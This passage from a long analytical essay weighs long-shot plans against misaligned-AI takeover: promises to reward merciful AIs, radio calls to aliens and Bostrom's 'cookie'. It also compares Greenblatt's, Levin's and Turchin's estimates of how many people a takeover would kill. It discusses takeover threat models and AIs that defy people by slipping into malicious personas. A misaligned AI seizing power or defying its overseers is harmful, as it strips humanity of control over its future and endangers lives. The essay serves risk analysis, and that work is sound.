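He therefore recommends preparing for good luck of an unknown kind. In a discussion published in November 2021, he admitted that he didn't know how to direct researchers. But he wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine learning projects without publishing them, because any world that got lucky would probably need such a group. A commenter under *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compared this kind of preparation to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs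 are.

Yudkowsky does not object to long odds as such. One reader of the dignity post defended a drastic scheme while admitting that its odds were low, then suggested, as another class of Hail Mary, pairing researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centres. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do something bad and then almost certainly die anyway. When the same reader brought up enhancing human intelligence, Yudkowsky doubted there would be time for that either, but favoured starting because it seemed "a bit more dignified".

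### An objection about gambling

One reader pointed out that maximizing expected log odds can lead to strange choices. Suppose you can either take a 0.5 per cent chance of survival or toss a fair coin that gives you 0.1 per cent on heads and 1 per cent on tails. The coin is the better choice because it gives you 0.55 per cent on average. But its average log odds equal those of a flat chance of about 0.32 per cent, so a person who followed the rule literally would turn it down. Such a person might even avoid learning how bad things were, since learning spreads the odds out as the coin does.

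Yudkowsky answered that the long-run goal is to maximize the plain probability of survival, and that log odds are a guide to the next move while the chances are very low. He compared this to a gambler who bets a fraction of his money each time. The gambler turns down a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling all his money and a 49 per cent chance of losing it, because he expects more good bets later.

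This answer also shows when a Hail Mary would be right. A gambler who needs to double his money and is sure he is making the last bet of his life should take the 51 per cent bet. A football team throws the long pass because the clock is about to run out, and would be foolish to throw it in the second quarter. So Yudkowsky and the people who want to call for help disagree partly about whether there is any direct work left to try.

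### Playing to your outs

Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to the slogan "dying with dignity". When he searched the web for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that Eli Rose had brought up in conversation. A player who is losing badly and tries to limit the damage will nearly always lose. The player should instead work out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and play so as to win if one of them turns up.

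A commenter said this was better known as running a Hail Mary. But Ladish's examples are all direct work: looking for alignment strategies, finding very talented researchers, and looking for policies that would buy time and calm the race between developers. He says you have to find a real out before you can play to it, and he admitted in the comments that he didn't know of any.

Several readers thought Ladish's phrase would encourage the habit that Yudkowsky was attacking. Unlike a *Magic* player, who knows what is in the deck, people in real life don't know all their options. One commenter suggested that anyone who adopted the phrase should first imagine somebody screaming at them that they would never know all their outs. A plan to buy time by any means can look rational to people who believe there is no other way to win, and they can act on that belief without stating it, simply by failing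 to ask what they have missed. The same commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so the phrase could do harm even if it misled very few people. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

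Another commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs without shared leadership would work at cross purposes. Someone else noted that the worst win beats the best loss in a game, but not in life. A desperate measure that improves our chances by 2 per cent may be worth a lot of suffering, but one that improves them by 0.02 per cent may not be, even if nothing better is available.

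Ladish accepts that "comfortable improbabilities" are a danger, but he distinguishes them from things that have to go right on any path to survival. If a good outcome needs five things to go right, it is reasonable to work on one of them even if you doubt that the other four will come together in time. Rescue by aliens or simulators is a separate path rather than one of the five. It matters only if the other paths fail, and it has several unlikely steps of its own.

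### Applying the test to the proposals

This argument implies that a Hail Mary should be judged by how much would be lost if the assumption it relies on were false. The proposals differ greatly on this measure.

| Proposal | What has to be true | What it costs if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to reward merciful AIs in simulations | People succeed somewhere, and the AI takes the promise seriously | The time it takes to write the promise down |
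| Bostrom's cookie | Developers can install a side goal, and some alien AIs are kind | Alignment researchers' time, and up to about 9 per cent of the endowment if the AI turns out well |
| Call for help by radio | Kind aliens live within a few light years | Up to about $8 million a year, and some risk of attracting attackers |
| Running an alien program | Its senders are kind | Everything, if our own AI would have been safe |

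"Who cares?" is a bad answer to the risk of attack because the AI may not kill us. Someone who gives humanity a 5 per cent chance of survival is still gambling with that chance, and with the survival of other people who think the odds are far better. The simulation promise is much better because people can make it without acting as though a rescue were coming, and it does no harm if no AI ever reads it.

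Counting in bits doesn't favour direct work in itself either. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, a project that really raises it to 0.2 per cent is worth one bit, whether it improves the AI or the chances of a rescue. Yudkowsky does rule out reaching 0.2 per cent by wishful thinking. His objections to the rescue plans are about whether anyone would pay for a rescue, and they don't depend on the attitude of the people proposing the plans.

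### What a point is worth

The complaint about wasted effort is partly a matter of arithmetic, like the sum for the risk of extinction but counting survival instead. If *p* now stands for the chance that direct work succeeds, and *r* for the chance that outside help saves people's lives if it fails, the chance of survival is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Adding a point to *p* raises this by 1 − *r* of a point, and adding a point to *r* raises it by 1 − *p*. So a point of outside help adds more only when rescue after a failure is more likely than success in the first place (*r* > *p*).

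Five MIRI researchers answered a survey in about 2021, and their estimates of the risk ran from 66 to 98 per cent, which would put *p* between 34 and 2 per cent. If *r* is 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, then for the least pessimistic of the five, a point of direct work adds 0.95 points to the chance of survival and a point of outside help adds 0.66. For the most pessimistic, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.98.

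Despair about direct work therefore strengthens the case for outside help less than one might expect. If *r* were 20 per cent and direct work had no chance, adding a percentage point to the chance of rescue would be worth only a quarter more than adding a point to the chance that direct work succeeds. The advantage is smaller still for anyone who thinks that a rescued humanity, confined to one planet, has lost much of what mattered. If a rescue is worth half as much as success, a point of direct work is worth more at any values of *p* and *r*.

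The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how many points a month's work or a million dollars can add to each, and these amounts differ by many powers of ten.

### How far effort can move the chance of rescue

The call for help does worst. If there is one other active civilization in the galaxy, $8 million of telescope time could add at most three in a hundred billion to *r*, because that is the chance that the civilization is near enough to arrive in time. Even Greenblatt's imaginary career, which lowered the risk by one in ten billion, would do about three times as much.

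Promises and letters do far better because they take very little work. Even if Turchin's figure of one per cent for his *Message* is ten thousand times too high, the chance is still one in a million, which is a good return on some months of writing and ten thousand times as much as that career offers. But the return falls quickly, because once a future AI can read that some people intend to reward mercy, another essay saying so tells it very little. So it makes sense to write the promise down once, carefully, and then return to other work.

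Plans that need a large budget or a career are harder to defend. A billion-dollar radio beacon would be the better purchase only if a great deal of alignment research were worthless. Bostrom's design competes with direct work for people as well as money, since the only people who could install a cookie in an AI's goals are those trying to give it decent goals.

Very little effort seems to have gone into these plans, and the literature is mostly drafts and forum posts. In the comments on *Plan E for AI Doom*, one person had thought about the problem for an hour and found nothing better than radio, and another offered to donate a modest amount. The post's author hoped someone would do the signal calculations properly and said the point was to start a list of ideas, not to carry out the ones in the post. Matolcsi's pledge has to be kept only if humanity succeeds. It is reasonable to warn that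 Hail Marys could drain effort from direct work, but they seem to have drained little so far.

The charge of giving up doesn't apply to one item in Plan E, which has nothing to do with aliens. Plan E suggests preparing leaflets, text messages and recordings that would tell people how to control pain, give psychological first aid and find their families if services collapsed, along with procedures for humanely closing places that keep animals. These would help in the last days of a doomed world, but also after an earthquake in a world that wasn't doomed.

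### How far effort can move the chance of success

Direct work would deserve less of the effort if there were nothing left to try. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the clearest estimate of how much there is still to gain. Greenblatt describes five situations, ranging from a great deal of political and institutional support for reducing the risk to almost none, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent in the best and 75 per cent in the worst. In the second worst, Plan D, the company's leaders give minimal support, and a small team inside it has limited computing power to get useful research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover to them. In the worst, Plan E (unrelated to the broadcast), hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort, and the thing to do is build political will.

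These are one researcher's guesses, and nobody can simply choose Plan A. A world that is ready for it probably differs from ours in other ways that also make it safer, so the extra effort can't account for the whole 68-point gap. But a project that closed just one part in twenty billion of the gap would do as much for survival as the call for help.

Greenblatt expects most of the useful work to be on Plans C and D, in the middle of his range, and stresses that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The harm from distraction therefore depends partly on who is distracted. A philosopher who spends a few months on acausal trade might never have worked at an AI company anyway, but it would be a serious loss if a member of Plan D's small team did the same.

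Others still hope for something near the top of the range. *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but thinks the plan plausible enough to aim for. It spent most of a year on the scenario, which is probably more work than anyone has put into broadcasting as a defence against AI. If the group is right that governments could still delay superintelligence by ten years, there is time left on the clock, and the football analogy counts against throwing a Hail Mary now.

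Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has kept working on AI risk. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research from then on. The people who shared the outlook behind "death with dignity" changed the kind of direct work they did, but didn't stop doing it or start counting on help from aliens, however readers took the phrase.

### Whether hope makes people relax

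The formula treats *p* and *r* as separate, but the complaint about complacency is that people who believe somebody will save them may work less hard at saving themselves. Suppose *p* is 30 per cent and a proposal raises *r* from zero to 5 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 30 to 33.5 per cent. If the good news also made people careless enough for *p* to fall to about 26 per cent, that gain would disappear. If the hope were false and *r* had not risen, any fall in *p* would reduce the chance of survival.

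Nobody has measured whether this happens, and people's reactions to Yudkowsky's pessimism suggest that it would be hard to predict. One reader said that the post, together with a report on an alignment problem, had convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves because they could no longer leave it to the experts. Another expected the post to demotivate many people and psychologically harm some of them. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Hope may also motivate some people and demotivate others.

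How much a rescue plan tempts people to relax must also depend on how good the outcome would be. A commenter on Plan E thought it preserved almost nothing they cared about, so it is unlikely to make them relax. The danger is greater with the simulation deal, because it offers people their lives and their planet. This may be why Matolcsi is careful to say that losing the rest of the universe would be a tragedy. Bostrom's description of his own idea as second-best also makes it less comforting.

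Matolcsi also considers what to tell the public. If an AI might well spare people, it is harder to say that AI will kill everyone's children. He thinks one can still truthfully say that there is a fairly large chance of it, because his deal might not protect people and a takeover could be very violent. He would put more emphasis on the takeover itself, since people dislike the idea of being ruled by AIs. He quotes with approval Christiano's view that a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions and would be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't.

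*Plan E for AI Doom* gives a reason to keep trying even if defeat in our world were certain. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, safety research, pressure on governments and campaigning for a pause all slightly increase the share of branches in which things go well, though the people doing the work may never live in one. Anyone who doubts many-worlds can reach the same conclusion by admitting that they might be wrong about being doomed.

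### Whether it makes the subject look foolish

Besides running up an $8 million telescope bill, the broadcast might damage the reputation of everyone else who works on AI risk. The evidence for this is anecdotal. A reader of the dignity post described a brother, whom the reader greatly respected, who had decided not to worry about AI at all because Yudkowsky's circle seemed like a cult. One of the brother's two main examples was Roko's basilisk, a notorious forum argument about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The threat is supposed to influence people who live before the AI exists and can only imagine it, so the argument belongs to the same family of ideas as anthropic capture and acausal trade.

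Yudkowsky's slogan also put people off, as several of his readers told him. A plain statement that we are probably all going to die may put off as many people as a letter to Andromeda, but if it is true, people need to know it. A supporter of outside help has to show that the strange part of the message is worth losing listeners over.

The harm to reputations must depend mostly on how public the proposal is. An essay on a specialist forum reaches people who have mostly heard stranger things, and a future AI can read it there as easily as anywhere else. A radio broadcast to aliens would make the news, and a politician deciding whether to regulate AI could easily remember the aliens and forget the rest. Yudkowsky told the reader with the drastic schemes to step back partly because such people damage the reputations of others who are gathering resources and watching for the first sign that things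 might go better than expected.

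## Whether outside help belongs in forecasts but not in plans

You can leave outside help out of your plans and still expect it to save a lot of people. Greenblatt takes roughly this position in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025). He thinks your plans probably shouldn't change much whether you expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of people or 90, because either way people would lose control of their future and most of the cosmic endowment would probably go to something much worse.

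The arithmetic mostly supports him. If you care only about people now alive, preventing a takeover is worth 3.6 times as much at 90 per cent as at 25 per cent. That difference could decide between two projects of similar merit, but a person's career options often differ in value by far more.

A commenter under Matolcsi's post reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If humanity succeeds in some branches and uses that success to bargain for mercy in others, each success is worth more because it also saves people elsewhere, but the ranking of outcomes stays the same. People should still try to win as much control over the future as they can, and use it to bargain afterwards. The commenter found the details of such trades interesting but not urgent.

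The same commenter used this point to defend Soares's 2022 essay, which Matolcsi had criticized for attacking weak arguments and ignoring the strong one. The commenter argued that the weak arguments needed an answer because people were using them to change what others do now, whereas the strong one doesn't change what anyone does. Greenblatt doubted that many people who cared about AI safety were working on decision-theory schemes to control an AI. He thought the essay's main message was that readers shouldn't feel better about their chances, and that the strong argument matters to that message. The little effort that has gone into Hail Marys so far suggests that he is right.

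Matolcsi agrees that working out these trades is probably not a top priority. Turchin considers them more important and calls outside help plan D, to be used if alignment, a pause, and confining or destroying the AI all fail. Turchin wants people to strengthen this plan by improving decision theory, studying commitments and messaging aliens. The commenter who gave insurance between civilizations a 30 per cent chance of saving us thought that designing such schemes was neither very important nor urgent, but that understanding how distant agents bargain in general could be both.

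The forecast matters more to people who judge AI mainly by their own chance of dying. Suppose a woman would accept a 10 per cent risk of death in return for the cures that superintelligence might bring. She should then accept at most an 11 per cent chance of a takeover if it would kill 90 per cent of people, or 20 per cent if it would kill half. Bostrom's life expectancy calculation uses similar reasoning, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how deadly a takeover would be.

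### How Greenblatt gets to half

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, about half of the people now alive will die. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25 per cent, meaning that the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the AIs turn them into someone very different without their informed consent, or make a digital copy of them that they would object to even after reflection.

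Much of Greenblatt's reasoning concerns industrial growth. An AI that built factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take living things apart for energy and materials. If it held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, it would kill everyone as a by-product. But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay its growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually reach, though a year's delay could lose it more than that if rival civilizations were nearby.

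Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to accept this loss, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get round to so small a task. Human organizations rarely manage tiny, cheap jobs unrelated to their main work. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the slight motive exists and is enough. He raises this a little because some AIs might care much more, or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

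If industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the violence of the takeover to kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The possibility that an AI actively wants to kill people, perhaps because of something it picked up in training, adds another 4 per cent to the chance of extinction. Together with the chance that industry kills everyone, these come to about 23 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining three-quarters of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so overall he expects about half of people to die.

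Readers thought Greenblatt was too hopeful about how violent an AI takeover would be. He had been moderately persuaded by the fact that human coups usually kill a small part of the population. One reader answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI would not. Another expected an AI to start a nuclear war if it had enough robots to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt thought such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

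Surviving in his sense could also be grim. An AI with only a slight motive to spare people might destroy the living world and keep them in shelters, so even if the chance of avoiding extinction is 75 per cent, the chance that life on Earth goes on could be lower.

### Kindness and payment

Greenblatt's 85 per cent combines two motives, only one of which involves outside help. The AI might care a little about people, or it might keep them alive as part of a trade with simulators, humans in other branches, or aliens it expected to meet. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gave a 35 per cent chance that the AI itself would care enough to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would make using that much worthwhile, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for something else.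 In another comment he guessed, without much confidence, that trade supplied about 60 per cent of the motive and kindness 40 per cent.

His forecast therefore depends heavily on outside help. He assumes that an AI with neither motive kills everyone, so kindness alone would leave roughly a 65 per cent chance that industry causes extinction, compared with his estimate of 15 per cent.

The estimate also depends heavily on the proviso. If the proviso always holds and the two motives are independent, the chance that the AI has at least one of them is 84 per cent, close to Greenblatt's original 85. If it holds only half the time, the chance falls to 59 per cent. Greenblatt accepts that the motives are linked. If he came to believe that people, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other people, he would become more pessimistic about both.

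Another reader put the chance that the AI would care "even a little" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with 1 per cent from preferences formed in training, 1 per cent from trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent from aliens. The reader thought that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. The reader also thought that the aliens would have to miss humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for the loss.

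Someone else questioned what it means to care slightly. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 per cent of it on apples. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise choose one more galaxy over them, even if it already had billions. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives something a small share of its wealth, however rich the agent turns out to be. He thinks humans often care this way and that an AI might too. Payment avoids the problem, because even an AI that always chooses the extra galaxy will give up one if it expects to get two in return.

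The commenter who was most doubtful about trade compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. A standard reply is that there might be other gods with different demands. Likewise, some buyers might want humans alive and free, while others might want frozen specimens or unaltered scans to study. An AI that hadn't met any buyers yet might keep scans, since it could sell them to almost anyone and rebuild the solar system later if a buyer preferred that.

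Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that most people consider about as bad as death. He also thought that keeping people physically alive would be only slightly harder for the AI than scanning them, because either way the main drawback is the delay while it rounds them up. The commenter still suspected that such powerful minds would respect our wishes about as much as we respect a tree's. If so, outside help might often preserve something of us without letting us go on living as we do now.

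### Estimates of different things

Turchin's estimate of 2 per cent is far lower than Greenblatt's, but the two measure different things. Turchin thinks a young AI should assign at least a 10 per cent chance to being in a simulation and about a 10 per cent chance to meeting aliens. In each case, Turchin gives a one in ten chance that sparing people makes a difference to the AI. On these figures, sparing people removes about a 2 per cent risk to the AI's own survival, 1 per cent from simulators and 1 per cent from aliens.

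How many AIs would act on this depends on how many resources they would need to spare us. Turchin suggests housing everyone in a space station with an apartment each. The station would need about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, roughly a billionth of the Earth, and would leave about 125 cubic metres for each person. An AI that mainly wanted to survive might think that worthwhile for a 2 per cent reduction in risk. But another commenter noted that freezing people or preserving their brains would take far fewer resources. Turchin's estimate also leaves out anyone who would reward the AI for harming us.

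In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi calls the simulation deal "a pretty strong case" against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 per cent. He asks people who give a higher figure to stop, or to explain what is wrong with the argument. His 80 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate, so someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent could agree with him completely.

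Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly all of them, because people who saw the oceans about to boil away would fight, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers. Levin also thinks that a misaligned AI may not be rational enough to weigh how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people, because current systems that defy people have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona.

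Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Levin calculates from this that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. That figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of humanity, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. But an AI could take over and kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to about 70 per cent. Some of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from different definitions of takeover.

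| Who | Figure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 50 per cent | Share of people now alive who die if AI takes over |
| Greenblatt | 25 per cent | Chance that everyone dies if AI takes over |
| Levin | 89 per cent | Share of people who die if AI takes over, apparently leaving out nearly bloodless takeovers |
| A reader of Greenblatt's post | 10 to 15 per cent | Chance that the AI cares even a little about sparing people, for any reason |
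| Turchin | 2 per cent | Risk to the AI's own survival that it avoids by sparing people |
| Matolcsi | No more than 80 per cent | Chance that AI kills literally everyone |

Averaging these would make no sense. But Levin agrees with Greenblatt that, on most views, the difference between their forecasts shouldn't change what people do.

### Whether "everyone dies" is a fair summary

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be a death sentence, and complains that people mishear him as describing a tiny risk that deserves a lot of attention.

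When the interviewer asked whether an AI might at least partly care about what we care about, Soares thought it might have some drives related to humans, but that this wouldn't end well. People found wolves useful and cared about them a little, but they cared more about having something that wasn't quite a wolf, so they bred them into dogs. He expects an AI to alter people in the same way until they suit its other preferences.

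*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the book's online supplement, adds that a superintelligence would have no reason to spend "a substantial fraction of the universe on us". Greenblatt and Matolcsi don't dispute that, because they are talking about a billionth of the universe or less.

Greenblatt thinks that people say "kill literally everyone" because the phrase is convenient, without seriously considering whether it is true. Some of them call their cause "notkilleveryoneism". He compares this to a person who says she works on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everyone in the United States, but who, if asked, would have to admit that she doesn't expect him to do that and mostly wants to keep him from gaining power. One forum writer he criticized changed a line about AI killing all humans to say that AI might do so.

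Greenblatt also felt that Yudkowsky and Soares had been somewhat disingenuous, since both admit when pressed that an AI might not kill everyone. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Soares says he is often happy to add this caveat, and was somewhat persuaded that leaving it out could mislead people. But he doesn't see why he should add it every time, since people who advise you to wear a seat belt don't add "unless anthropic immortality is real" (the idea that you can never experience your own death because some version of you always survives).

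The seat-belt comparison fits the sale of stored minds quite well, because many people would regard that as a kind of death. It fits the simulation deal less well, because if a real AI spares the Earth, people go on living in the ordinary sense. A warning can leave out a one in a million exception for simplicity, but omitting a 50 per cent chance changes what the warning means.

The commenter who defended Soares's essay thought that arguments about simulations could make almost any claim false. For example, if humanity succeeds, someone could simulate many early Earths where AI improves slowly, and anyone who now predicts fast progress would then be wrong about what most people will experience. Greenblatt answered that Matolcsi's scheme doesn't need this trick, because it can save lives in the real world.

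They also disagreed about how to describe the harm. Greenblatt preferred Christiano's sentence about billions of deaths and an irreversible mistake, which Matolcsi also quotes. The commenter thought the sentence understated the harm enormously, because the greater loss is humanity's whole future.

In his reply to Greenblatt's post, Soares was glad that Greenblatt had stressed that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future permanently and leave people, at best, as something like zoo animals. Both could therefore endorse a warning that a takeover would be permanent and might well kill everyone. The book's title goes further, since it also implies that building superintelligence leads to a takeover. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at 35 per cent and the chance of extinction if one happens at 25 per cent, which makes the chance of extinction through takeover about 9 per cent. Yudkowsky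 and Soares can reasonably defend a much higher number, but they can't dismiss Greenblatt's objection as a quibble about wording.

### Small chances and Pascal's mugging

People who dismiss Hail Marys sometimes compare them to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people in another universe. He is almost certainly lying, but if you give him even one chance in a hundred billion of telling the truth, refusing leads to ten deaths on average. If you still refuse, he can name a bigger number, and your doubts may not grow as fast as the number. A person who always multiplied the chance by the stakes would have to pay anyone who made a big enough threat.

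The puzzle is a good reason to distrust an argument when the chance is tiny, nobody has evidence about its size, and the argument works only because the prize is so large. Greenblatt's forecast may be badly wrong, but it doesn't depend on a huge prize. When the commenter who had raised Pascal's wager described trade as a reason for the AI to keep people "just in case", Greenblatt replied that he thought it likely that someone would pay.

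The call for help by radio is much closer to a Pascal's mugging. Even on generous assumptions, its chance of bringing a rescue in time is about three in a hundred billion. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is an expected quarter of a life saved, for up to $8 million a year. The plan looks attractive only if the rescue also counts as saving the 80 quadrillion people who might live on Earth over the next billion years, which raises the figure to 2.4 million lives without making a rescue any more likely.

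Some of these plans work only if the AI acts on a tiny chance of reward. Miller and avturchin's reasoning implies that an AI should spare us for a one in a hundred billion chance of earning aliens' goodwill, if that goodwill is worth enough planets. An AI that accepted this would be easy to exploit, so a sensible one might ignore such small chances. The simulation deal can work with better odds, since Turchin's figures imply a 1 per cent chance that the AI is in a simulation where mercy matters. At those odds, Matolcsi's offer of ten planets would be too small, but a hundred would be just enough, and a successful civilization could easily give that many.

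One reader of Greenblatt's post did not know how seriously to take its percentages, and suspected that people know too little to give any number. Greenblatt called the post "pretty low-effort notes" and was sorry that the forum's editors had featured it instead of something better. But people who know too little to put the chance that everyone dies at 50 per cent also know too little to put it at 99 per cent.

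Rough guesses do more damage in plans than in forecasts. If a funder guesses the value of twenty long shots that are all worthless, the one that looks best will be the one she has overestimated most, and if she trusts her guesses she will fund it. A forecaster who adds up twenty rough guesses makes mistakes in both directions, and some of them cancel out. Direct work is uncertain too, but researchers can test some of their methods on existing models and drop the ones that fail, whereas nobody can test whether distant simulators will give us anything in return.
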